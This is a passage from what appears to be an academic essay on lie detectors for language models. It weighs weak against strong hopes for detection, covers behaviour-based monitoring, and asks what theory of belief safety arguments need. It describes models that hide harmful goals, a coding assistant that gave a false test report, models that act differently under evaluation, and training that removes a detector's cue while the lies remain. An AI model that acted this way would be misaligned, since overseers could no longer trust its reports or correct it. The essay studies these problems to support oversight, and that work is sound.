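Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many for finding models with undesirable goals. It could detect lies or something that tends to accompany them, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about belief, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They think current methods fall far short of the strong hope, but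 that the weak one remains plausible.

The weak hope requires very little philosophy. A company that wants to stop an agent from deleting its customers' data can label past sessions by whether data disappeared and choose the detector that best predicts those labels. Even an eliminativist, who thinks there are no beliefs to detect, could do all of this. She could also test whether a model behaves differently when its prompt makes it more obvious that it is being evaluated. Smith and colleagues mention this test as a way to study the problem without deciding what the model believes.

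For some purposes, predicting a model's behavior is better than detecting its lies. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it. Such a model would deny the goal sincerely, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

To fix the fault, the developers of the coding assistant with the false test report also need to know whether it misread the results or misreported them. They can learn much of this from its dispositions, by checking whether it goes on to repair the failures and whether it reports them correctly when nothing depends on the answer. This takes a working notion of belief, but belief* would be enough, so the developers needn't decide whether the model has beliefs in any fuller sense.

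Developers who reward a model for passing a lie detector need to know more exactly what the detector measures than developers who only use it to flag possible lies. If it responds to nervous phrasing, training will remove the phrasing and may leave the lies. The correlation between phrasing and lying, which may have been good enough for flagging lies before training, can then disappear.

The strong hope does depend on a theory of belief. A single harmful act might be a mistake that won't happen again, but a model that knows it has a harmful goal is likely to pursue it in situations nobody has tested, so evidence about belief is valuable in arguing that a model is safe to release. Anyone making that argument has to specify whether the believer is the trained model or a persona, in which contexts the belief has to appear, and whether a probe that detects nothing counts as evidence that the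 belief is absent. These choices would determine whether the Bird Labs organism passes or fails.
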